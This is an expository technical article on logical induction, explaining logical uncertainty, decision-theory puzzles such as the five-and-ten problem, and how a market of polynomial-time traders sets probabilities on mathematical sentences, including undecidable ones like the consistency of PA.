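# Logical induction and decision problems: traders, market prices and the payout of bets on undecidable sentences

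## Mathematical sentences as things to bet on

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The method runs an imaginary market in which simple programs buy and sell contracts on mathematical statements, and the price of a contract serves as the probability of the statement. It is relevant to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, because what a computer program will do is a mathematical fact.

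### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Thinking harder can't reveal how a hidden coin landed, but it could in principle reveal the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. A short program would print that digit if it ran long enough, but no computer could finish in any realistic time, so a person who knows exactly what pi is can still have no idea whether the digit is a 7. Without a shortcut to such distant digits, 10 per cent is a sensible estimate of the probability that it is. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define logical uncertainty as uncertainty of this kind, about the consequences of what one already believes.

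Ordinary probability theory does not allow the 10 per cent. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows by calculation alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and a reasoner who keeps the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the denial makes the probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The rule fits only a logically omniscient reasoner, one who gives every theorem probability 1 from the outset, however long the proof. The same problem arises with equivalent statements, which should have equal probabilities, but proving the equivalence can take a lot of computation, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety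 (ARCHES)* (2020) notes.

One repair is to apply the rule only after the reasoner has proved the implication, and the philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar proposal in 1967. But the difficulty is choosing a number before the proof is found, and this repair doesn't determine which number to choose.

The standard defence of the probability rules does not help either. It holds that a reasoner who breaks the rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker can guarantee the reasoner a loss by knowing just one logical fact the reasoner lacks. A bookmaker who had computed the digit and found a 3 could sell the reasoner a thousand contracts on "it is a 7" at 10 cents each and be certain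 of keeping the $100. A reasoner would therefore again have to be logically omniscient to avoid every Dutch book.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A reasoner that starts from a computable assignment will therefore be wrong somewhere, and repeatedly correcting the probabilities as proofs come in makes them swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable values.

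### Sentences that no proof reaches

Here, a sentence is a statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, which has symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, meaning that any sentence that follows from members of the set also belongs to it. The theories that matter here start from axioms that a machine can recognise. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. A refutation of a sentence is a proof of its negation. A sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

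Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. A few of its axioms specify how successor, addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine.

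A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. PA can express its own consistency because proofs are finite strings of symbols, which numbers can encode. The sentence amounts to "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PA does not prove this sentence if PA is consistent. Showing that PA does not refute it either requires the slightly stronger assumption that PA proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that ...", where a finite calculation can check the property in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls this condition 1-consistency, and it holds if the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms. If PA is 1-consistent, the consistency of PA is undecidable in PA,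 and it will serve as the standing example of an undecidable sentence.

Undecidability is relative to a theory. If the consistency of PA is added to PA as a new axiom, the enlarged theory proves it in one line. But the enlarged theory also has undecidable sentences, as does every further extension whose axioms a machine can recognise, provided these theories are consistent.

PA proves the correct result of every computation that finishes, so a long enough search through its proofs would settle what the far digit of pi is. The same search would never decide whether PA is consistent.

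### Shares and prices

Garrabrant and colleagues represent the growth of mathematical knowledge by a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, with one set for each day. Dₙ contains everything proved up to day n, and no sentence is ever removed. In their usual example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. They also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

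The reasoner tries to assign good probabilities to sentences well before the deductive process reaches them. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price of a share that day, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. If "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" has a price of 0.10, anyone may buy a share from the reasoner for 10 cents or sell one to it for the same amount. A buyer gains 90 cents if the sentence is true and loses 10 cents if it is false. Over many sentences of this sort, buyers break even when one in ten is true. At any other frequency, either buying or selling makes money on average, so anyone who spots a mathematical pattern that the prices don't reflect can profit from it.

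Recording prices day by day also separates what a reasoner has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum before they can say that it is even too. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column of prices a day, with more computing power each time. It is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading program can exploit its prices. This is weaker than requiring immunity to every Dutch book, because bets that would take too much computation to find don't count.

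### Choosing when the choice is a mathematical fact

If an agent is a deterministic program with output A(), then "A() = 10" is the same kind of sentence as one about a digit of pi. An agent that knows its own code can prove which action it will take if it has enough time, and is otherwise logically uncertain about it. In both cases it has to compare the available actions, though it will take only one of them.

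Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can fail. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Their example agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = 5 the payoff is x, and if A() = 10 the payoff is y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

This can go wrong. Suppose the search finds a proof of the sentence "if A() = 5 the payoff is 5, and if A() = 10 the payoff is 0". The agent then takes the $5 and receives $5, as the sentence says. "A() = 10" is now false, and in formal logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so the claim about the $10 bill holds too. The agent's theory can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, any theory that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence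 itself. With a long enough search, the agent finds this proof and takes the $5. More thinking will not correct the mistake, because every step of the reasoning is valid.

The logical "if" is evidently not the one that a decision needs. Conditional expectation offers another. It is the expected value of a quantity given that the agent does in fact take an action. To compute it for a payoff U and an action a, one weights each possible payoff u by

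P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

and adds up the results. For an action that the agent is certain not to take, the numerator and the denominator are both zero and the fraction has no value. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* accordingly states its version of the formula only for propositions with probability above zero.

Counterfactual expectation is the expected value an agent assigns to what would happen if it took an action, and it has to exist even for actions the agent knows it will not take. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, while evidential decision theory uses conditional expectation instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal theory replaces the standard conditional probability with a causal one.

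The two theories can disagree even when every action has positive probability. The encyclopedia's example is a pair of psychological twins who must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Suppose both get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets $4 and a lone cooperator nothing, and each twin expects the other to make the same choice with probability 0.9. The conditional expectation is 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 for cooperating and 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $4 = $1.30 for defecting, so evidential decision theory favours cooperation. But one twin's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns $1 more whatever the other twin does, so causal decision theory favours defection. The theories disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor takes the place of the twin.

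Causal decision theory avoids the division by zero, but it needs an account of where its counterfactual values come from. For a deterministic agent that takes the $5, "A() = 10" contradicts arithmetic, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover logical impossibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the case with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician considering what would follow if the theorem were false would have talked about non-modular elliptic curves. Since the proof of 1994, any answer follows in formal logic, including 1 = 2. The 1993 answer still seems better, but Garrabrant and colleagues know of no satisfactory theory that explains why, and they have no guarantee that a logical inductor would give it.

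### Guarantees in place of definitions

Even if no real agent is ever quite certain of its own action, that uncertainty doesn't ensure that it judges the alternatives well. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Such damage would have many other bad effects, so the agent expects going right to turn out badly and keeps going left. Its conditional expectation for the right-hand path is well defined, but it is based almost entirely on the effects of broken circuits rather than on the path itself.

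In a learning-theoretic approach, researchers aim to prove a theorem about learning from experience instead of finding the correct definition of a counterfactual. The theorem would show that if an agent repeatedly faces similar decisions, its beliefs about the result of each action will approach the truth, or its rewards will come close to a stated benchmark. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, an agent that occasionally takes the $10 will observe that it receives $10, so a sound learning method cannot keep predicting $0.

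However, the agent must not be able to foresee these experiments. If it can tell when it is about to experiment, it may treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Even unforeseen experiments can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, whereas a settled policy of stealing would keep the applicant from being hired. An agent that learned from its random thefts would therefore overrate stealing. A learning guarantee depends on the quality of the agent's feedback, and the agent gets no feedback from actions it never takes.

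A market in sentences has the same gap. In an abridged draft of August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues defined a share as paying $1 if its sentence "gets proven"; in the full paper, a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true. The wording makes no difference for the digit of pi, but it makes a large one for the consistency of PA when PA is the theory behind the deductive process. Under the draft's wording, neither a share in that sentence nor a share in its negation ever pays anything, although the two together should be worth exactly $1. Under the later wording, one of them is worth $1, but nobody will ever pay that dollar, so its owner can raise money only by selling the share. A share in "if I had taken the other bill, I would have received $10" is in much the same position once the agent has made its choice, because nothing ever settles the bet.

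## How traders bet and how the market sets prices

The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at the prices it sets, so if those prices are bad enough, a trader can keep taking money from it forever. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every deductive process, a computer can produce prices that no efficient trading program can exploit. Their proof gives an algorithm that simulates the traders and picks prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

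### Orders written as formulas

A trader's order for one day is called a trading strategy. It is a finite list of sentences, each with a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. For example, a trader could set its purchase on day 7 by the formula max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)), where φ and ψ are sentences and P₆(φ) is the price of φ on day 6. If φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, the trader buys 0.3 of a share. If ψ costs 50 cents or more, it buys nothing.

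Because a trader states its bets as formulas instead of plain numbers, it commits to a response for every possible price before the algorithm chooses the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues allow the formula for a trader's order to use only prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and the expression 1/max(1, x), which permits division but never by zero. Any such formula is continuous, so the order doesn't jump as prices change.

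The strategy also records cash. Suppose a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents. It spends $1.20 and receives 60 cents, and the whole trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. In general, a trade on day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁ that the trader's formula returns, and so on. Each bracket stands for one share minus its price. At the current prices every bracket equals zero, so a trade neither gains nor loses anything at the moment it happens. The trader profits only if the shares turn out to be worth more than it paid, or less than it received for them.

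A trader is an infinite sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in fewer steps than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Traders therefore get more time to analyse the market each day, within this limit. The exact limit is not essential, but a stricter one would produce a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

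A trader can be useful without having a view on whether a sentence is true. In one example from the 2016 paper, a trader compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation ¬¬φ ("it is not the case that φ is false"). It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and the number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 45 cents, it buys 0.05 of a share of φ and sells 0.05 of a share of ¬¬φ. The two holdings cancel whatever φ means, and the trader keeps a quarter of a cent.

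### A sentence about its own price

Continuity matters because prices depend on orders and orders depend on prices. This circularity becomes a problem for sentences that refer to their own prices. The prices are the output of a computation, so the language of arithmetic can describe them. A standard construction due to Gödel then yields a sentence χ that is true exactly when the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents.

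Suppose a trader could use a rule with a jump in it, buying one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise selling one. At a price of 49 cents, χ is true, so the trader pays 49 cents for a share worth $1 and gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false, so the trader sells a worthless share and gains 50 cents. At any other price, the trader gains more than 50 cents. Since there is such a sentence for every day, the trader would gain at least 50 cents a day forever, whatever the prices were.

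A continuous rule cannot do this. Suppose the trader buys 100 × (0.50 − p) shares at price p, up to a limit of one share bought or sold. It buys a full share at 49 cents or less and sells a full share at 51 cents or more. Between those prices its order shrinks steadily, reaching zero at 50 cents. χ is false at exactly 50 cents, but the trader has ordered nothing and so makes nothing. The same holds for any continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another, because the order must be zero at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on precision, meaning that a trader can see the prices, but a small enough change in them makes no practical difference to what it does.

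The same mechanism determines the reasoner's beliefs about such sentences. In the August 2016 draft, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence for each day that is true when its own price that day is below 80 cents. The prices of these sentences approach 80 cents, so closely that efficient traders cannot tell whether a given price will be above or below it. They compare this to asking a person how likely it is that a brain scanner, at ten tomorrow morning, will read their belief in this very claim as below 80 per cent. Confidence in either answer would make that answer wrong, so the belief stays around 80 per cent.

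### What holdings are worth before the proofs arrive

To judge whether a trader is winning, one has to value its shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. The 2016 paper values them under every truth assignment that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

In the paper, a world is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "not", "and", "or" and "if", so that, for example, exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true. A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. A world in which the far digit of pi is both a 3 and a 7 remains plausible until the deductive process has produced enough sentences to exclude it, because ruling it out requires facts about numbers as well as the meanings of those words.

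The weak standard keeps the valuation computable. A trader's holdings on any day involve finitely many sentences, so a program can run through the possible combinations of their truth values. No program can decide in general whether a combination is consistent with everything PA proves. The weak standard does build classical propositional logic into the market, an assumption some other versions drop.

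In a world W, a share of φ is worth W(φ), which is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. The worth of a trader on day n is the total, over all its trades so far, of

(number of shares bought) × (W(φ) − price paid),

with sales as negative purchases. A single purchase of an undecided sentence at 25 cents is therefore worth 75 cents in some plausible worlds and minus 25 cents in others.

A trader exploits a sequence of prices if the set of numbers

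{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader must risk only a fixed amount, while its possible gains grow beyond every limit. A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a sequence is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. Through day 99, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and the trader's worth in those worlds falls to minus $49.50. On day 100, those worlds are no longer plausible. The trader has now paid $50 for shares worth $100, and gains another 50 cents each later day. Because its worth never falls below minus $49.50 and grows without limit, the trader exploits the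 prices.

The other example needs no proof of the sentence. Let φ be the consistency of PA, which PA can neither prove nor disprove if PA is 1-consistent. Suppose that φ always costs 55 cents and ¬φ always costs 40 cents. A trader that buys one share of each every day pays 95 cents for the pair. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1. The trader gains 5 cents a day in all of these worlds and so exploits the prices here too.

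A trader that buys only φ at 55 cents does not exploit the market. Its possible gains grow without limit, but so do its possible losses, because no proof ever rules out the worlds in which φ is false. The table compares the three traders' worth in the plausible worlds.

| End of day | Buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, proof on day 100 | Buys φ and ¬φ for 95 cents | Buys φ alone at 55 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
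| 1 | −$0.50 or $0.50 | $0.05 | −$0.55 or $0.45 |
| 99 | −$49.50 or $49.50 | $4.95 | −$54.45 or $44.55 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $5.00 | −$55.00 or $45.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | $50.00 | −$550.00 or $450.00 |

The deductive process can also help a trader without settling either sentence the trader has bet on. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and a trader has spent $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", in every plausible world at least one of the two batches is worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

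In each of these cases, the definition credits the trader with money it may never receive. Counting only what the trader could raise by reselling its shares would give a different definition of exploitation.

The definition is also more lenient than a traditional Dutch book argument, in which a single guaranteed loss is enough to show that a reasoner's probabilities are faulty. A trader can win a billion dollars without exploiting the prices, as long as there is a limit to its winnings. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if someone alters its prices on finitely many days. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that the prices are good on any particular day.

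### Prices at which an order cannot gain

The algorithm has to set each day's prices after the traders have submitted their formulas, which it can use as input. The simplest case is a single trader on a single day.

Let V be a candidate list of prices, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at those prices. The algorithm would like prices at which the trader orders nothing. Consider the following rule for adjusting the price of each sentence in the order:

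new price of φ = V(φ) + T(V)[φ], cut off at 0 and at 1.

Adding a number of shares to a price moves the price in the right direction, up when the trader buys and down when it sells, though it makes little sense as economics. The rule turns one list of prices between 0 and 1 into another, and it is continuous because the trader's formulas are continuous. A list of prices is a point in a square if the order involves two sentences, a point in a cube if it involves three, and so on. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous function from such a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself.

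At a fixed point the adjustment changes no price. For a given sentence this can happen in three ways: the trader orders no shares, buys at $1, where the cut-off prevents a rise, or sells at zero, where it prevents a fall. A buyer at $1 cannot make a profit, since no share is ever worth more. A seller at zero cannot either, since it receives nothing and may owe a dollar. The trader's profit on each sentence, and therefore its total profit, is zero or less in every world.

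The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out exactly. But profit varies continuously with prices, so some nearby rational prices limit the trader's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. To find them, the algorithm goes through all finite lists of rational prices, tests each against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, and stops at the first list that passes. The trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on. The total never exceeds $1, so the trader cannot exploit these prices.

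Defeating one trader does not make the prices sensible. If the only trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day at any price, the fixed point is $1, which is correct. But if the only trader instead buys "1 + 1 = 3" in the same way, the price of that sentence is also $1. This part of the algorithm does not use the deductive process. It only finds prices at which the order it receives cannot make a profit, so whether the prices are sensible depends on which traders' orders it receives.

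### Keeping traders within an allowance

Adding up all the traders' orders and setting prices against the total works only if each trader's losses are limited. Suppose one trader gains 50 cents every day and another loses 50 cents every day. Their combined profit is always zero, so the combined trader does not exploit the prices, even though the first trader does.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each trader an allowance of b dollars. On each day, the algorithm works out how much money the trader has left in each plausible world, which is b plus the worth of its earlier trades in that world. If the new trade could lose more than that in some plausible world, the algorithm shrinks the whole trade by the factor

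(money left in W) / (possible loss in W),

using the world W in which this factor is smallest. Once a trader's own trades would have used up the allowance in some world that was plausible at the time, the algorithm cancels all its later trades.

A trader with a $2 allowance buys one share of an undecided sentence each day at 60 cents. After three days it is down $1.80 in the worst plausible world, which leaves it 20 cents. A fourth share could lose 60 cents, so the algorithm cuts the purchase to a third of a share, and the trader never trades again. If the deductive process had listed the sentence on day 3, the trader would have been $1.20 ahead in every remaining plausible world. It would have had $3.20 available on day 4 and could have kept trading.

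Proofs therefore affect prices by changing how much traders can bet. A new theorem rules out some plausible worlds, which raises the least that some traders can be worth and lets them place larger orders. Traders who bet against the theorem get no such increase, because the worlds in which they lose remain. This is why a buyer of "1 + 1 = 3" cannot hold the price at $1 indefinitely in a market with other traders. It would have to keep buying as they sold, and its allowance would run out.

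An allowance of b dollars does not change the trades of a trader whose losses never reach b dollars. By definition, a trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so some whole-dollar allowance is large enough to leave all its trades unchanged. For the trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, $50 is enough.

### Pooling all the traders

The algorithm next needs a list of every efficiently computable trader. It builds this list from all pairs of a program and a polynomial, because no general procedure can tell which programs always finish within a polynomial number of steps. For each pair, it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid trading strategy by then, the algorithm uses it; otherwise, that entry trades nothing for the day. Every entry is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears in the list, often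 more than once.

The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, which the paper calls the trading firm. Trader number k joins on day k. Nobody knows in advance how large an allowance a trader needs, so the firm includes a separate copy of each trader for every allowance of 1, 2, 3, … dollars. It multiplies the trades of the copy of trader k with an allowance of b dollars by 2^−(k+b).

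This computation is finite on any one day, even though it covers infinitely many copies. Only n traders have joined by day n, and the algorithm can compute a limit on how much they could have lost by then. All copies of a trader with allowances above that limit place the same order, so the algorithm can add their weights together in one step.

On each day n, the algorithm uses the past prices and the day's plausible worlds to apply the allowances, then adds up the weighted orders to get the firm's order. It then searches for prices at which this order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These prices become the reasoner's probabilities for the day.

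The proof that nobody exploits them is now short. Suppose that trader k did. Dropping its trades before day k would change its worth by a limited amount, so what remains would still exploit the prices, and some copy with a large enough allowance b would do so as well. In the firm, this copy's gains count with the weight 2^−(k+b). That weight may be tiny, but it is fixed, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. All the other copies together can cost the firm at most $2, because a copy with allowance b′ loses at most b′ dollars and the weighted sum of all the allowances is

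Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^−(k+b) = 2.

The firm would therefore have unlimited possible gains and limited losses. But the algorithm chose the prices so that the firm's total gain stays below $1 in every world. This contradiction shows that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices.

The same sums limit how much each copy can be worth. The firm's worth is below $1 and the other copies have lost at most $2, so the copy of trader k with allowance b can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before weighting. For the tenth trader on the list with an allowance of $50, that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ dollars. This ceiling is finite, as the criterion requires, but it is of little use for judging how well the market does in any realistic time.

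In the 2016 draft, Garrabrant and colleagues explain the result by tracking the money in the market. With finitely many traders, the reasoner can give each one $1 and look for prices at which their orders balance, so that for every share one trader buys, another sells one. Money then only moves between traders, except in net purchases at $1 and net sales at $0, neither of which can bring a profit. The reasoner adds a little money because it can only approximate the balancing prices, but it halves the error each day and never adds more than $1 in total. The market therefore contains a finite amount of money, so no trader can become infinitely rich. With the shrinking weights, the same argument works for an infinite list of traders.

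### The cost of the computation

The price search is extremely slow. If the firm's order involves 100 sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of truth values to check for each list of prices. Even if the algorithm tried only prices in whole cents, there would be more than 10²⁰⁰ lists. Garrabrant and colleagues give no exact running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. They call the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The reasoner also has far more computing time than any of the traders it has to resist.

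Every logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to each theorem of PA, but no program can compute a general bound on how long this takes, however the inductor is implemented. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 1 per cent, and give a day after which the price would stay above 99 cents if the sentence were a theorem. Anyone with this program could find out whether a given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin whose guaranteed price level is violated after the given day. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price settles below $1, by one of the limit theorems for logical inductors, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end, which would decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. No program can do that, so the supposed program cannot exist.

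The algorithm also has no way to direct its computing time toward a question that matters. A person who needs to know about Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would work on related problems. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a small version, with very fast traders and approximate prices in a limited subject, might still work well in practice, but they had not tested one.

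### Starting money as a prior

The weights 2^−(k+b) correspond to prior probabilities in Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis. After an observation, she multiplies each one by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In a simple market, money follows exactly the same rule. Suppose traders A and B have $1 each. A thinks φ is 80 per cent likely and B thinks it is 40 per cent likely, and each spends all its money on shares of φ and ¬φ in proportion to these probabilities. Together they spend $1.20 on φ and 80 cents on ¬φ, and the price that balances the market is 60 cents for φ, the average of their opinions weighted by their money. A now holds 1⅓ shares of φ and B holds two-thirds of a share. If φ turns out to be true, A has $1.33 and B has 67 cents, so A owns two-thirds of the money.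 A Bayesian who had given the two opinions equal prior probability would now give A's opinion a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = ⅔.

The traders in the 2016 algorithm do not have to bet like this, so the match is not exact. A trader that profits can place larger orders, but whether it does depends on its own formulas. The general pattern is still similar. A trader with more money behind its orders can move prices more, and one that starts with very little has to be right many times before it has much effect.

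Garrabrant and colleagues relate their method to the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner predicts a stream of observations by considering every computable hypothesis about it, giving simpler ones more prior weight, and updating by Bayes' theorem. No computer can do this exactly, whereas the logical induction algorithm is computable. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses also has to predict the whole stream, while a trader can specialise in a single kind of mistake, such as different prices for φ and ¬¬φ, and ignore everything else. The prices combine many such small corrections, even if no single trader covers all of mathematics.

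The starting weights are partly arbitrary, like a prior. They depend on each trader's position in the list, and the same programs can be listed in many orders. Different orders produce different prices, but the proof works for any order. Two logical inductors over PA can therefore disagree widely on any given day while both satisfy the criterion.

### From inexploitable prices back to a market

The algorithm starts with traders and produces prices. Conversely, for any sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion, whatever method produced it, one can describe a market of traders that has these prices.

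The construction starts with a single trader T that does not exploit the prices and has an allowance. It then adds another trader M, which places exactly the opposite of T's order each day at the given prices. When T buys three shares, M sells three. The two orders cancel, so the given prices balance the market.

So far the argument would work for any prices, including terrible ones, but the allowances rule those out. In each world, M loses whatever T gains. If T exploited the prices, M's losses would eventually exceed any allowance, and M could no longer match T's orders. Because T does not exploit the prices, its gains must have a ceiling if its losses stay within its allowance. Its gains also have a ceiling if it reaches the allowance and stops trading. M's losses are therefore limited, and an allowance larger than that limit lets M continue for ever.

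With several traders, M takes the opposite side of their combined order. The full list of efficient traders is infinite, and although each trader's gains have a ceiling, the ceilings may grow quickly along the list. If trader k could gain up to 4ᵏ dollars and had a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the weighted gains could add up to an unlimited total, even though the weighted allowances had a finite sum. The weights must therefore shrink fast enough to keep the total gain finite too. Suitable weights always exist, because each trader's weight can be divided by its ceiling, but the argument gives no method for computing them.

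With such weights, every logical inductor has the same prices as some market that contains all the efficient traders, each with a limited allowance, and one additional trader, M. The market picture therefore covers every logical inductor, not just the 2016 algorithm. It does not offer another way to find good prices, because describing what M does requires already knowing the prices.

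## What a share of an undecidable sentence pays

Let C be the sentence that PA is consistent, and assume PA is 1-consistent, so PA neither proves nor refutes C. Garrabrant and colleagues value a share in C at $1 in plausible worlds where C is true and $0 in those where it is false, and both kinds of world stay plausible forever. Demski (2021), in comments on his essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives the share only a resale payout, which is the price it fetches on a later market day.

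The two accounts give the same result for a share that a trader has bought and sold again, but they can give different results for shares it still holds. This difference affects which prices count as exploitable.

### Settling every share overnight

Demski suggests imagining that no trader holds a share for longer than a night. Each morning the market maker buys back every share at the new day's price, and a trader who wants to keep its position buys the same number again, which it can always afford to do with the money it just received. The market maker must set a sentence's price to $1 once the deductive process lists that sentence, and to $0 once it lists the negation. A share of a provable sentence therefore pays out through an overnight change in price, as any other share does.

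Suppose a trader buys one share of C at 60 cents on day 1, the price then moves to 64, 58 and 70 cents, and the trader leaves the market on day 4. Under overnight settlement, the trader pays 60 cents and receives 64, pays 64 and receives 58, and pays 58 and receives 70. The trader has paid $1.82 and received $1.92, a gain of 10 cents. A trader who kept the share from day 1 to day 4 would also have gained 10 cents, by buying at 60 and selling at 70.

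The match is exact for any pattern of trades. Let xⱼ be the number of shares the trader buys on day j, with sales as negative purchases, let Pⱼ be the price that day, and let Hᵢ = x₁ + … + xᵢ be the number it holds after trading on day i. Overnight settlement pays it Hᵢ × (Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ) between day i and day i + 1. A share bought on day j is part of the holding on every night from then on, so by day n it has contributed

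(Pⱼ₊₁ − Pⱼ) + (Pⱼ₊₂ − Pⱼ₊₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁).

All the prices in between cancel, which leaves Pₙ − Pⱼ. Adding up over all the purchases gives

Σᵢ Hᵢ · (Pᵢ₊₁ − Pᵢ) = Σⱼ xⱼ · (Pₙ − Pⱼ),

where i runs from 1 to n − 1 and j from 1 to n. The left side adds up the overnight payouts. The right side compares what the trader paid for each share with today's price. If the trader in the example had bought two shares on day 1 and a third on day 2, the left side would be 2 × 4 − 3 × 6 + 3 × 12 = 26 cents, and the right side 2 × 10 + 1 × 6 = 26 cents.

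Overnight settlement therefore changes when a trader records its gains and losses, but not their size. It also applies to sellers. A trader who sells a share of C at 70 cents gains 12 cents if the price then falls to 58.

The arithmetic takes each day's price as given, but one commenter in the thread questioned whether the market determines it. Two traders can disagree about an undecidable sentence for ever, since no proof will settle it. Suppose one buys a share of C at any price below about 80 cents, and the other sells a share at any price above about 40. Each changes its order smoothly over a narrow band around its limit, so both follow the continuity rule. At every price between the two bands, one trader buys a share and the other sells one, so the market balances. If the market maker posts 45 cents today and 75 cents tomorrow, with no new theorem to justify the change, resale payout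 moves 30 cents from the seller to the buyer, even though the price change does not alter the value of either trader's holdings in any plausible world.

Demski replied that the market maker sets the price exactly where purchases and sales balance, and he stressed continuity, which guarantees that such a price exists. There may be many such prices, but the commenter conceded that the example depends on both traders behaving this way. A third trader whose order shrinks steadily as the price rises would leave only one balancing price, and the full list of efficient traders contains many like that. The price also can't move between 45 and 75 cents forever, because a trader who buys near the bottom and sells near the top would make almost 30 cents on each round trip. Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to prove that every price converges.

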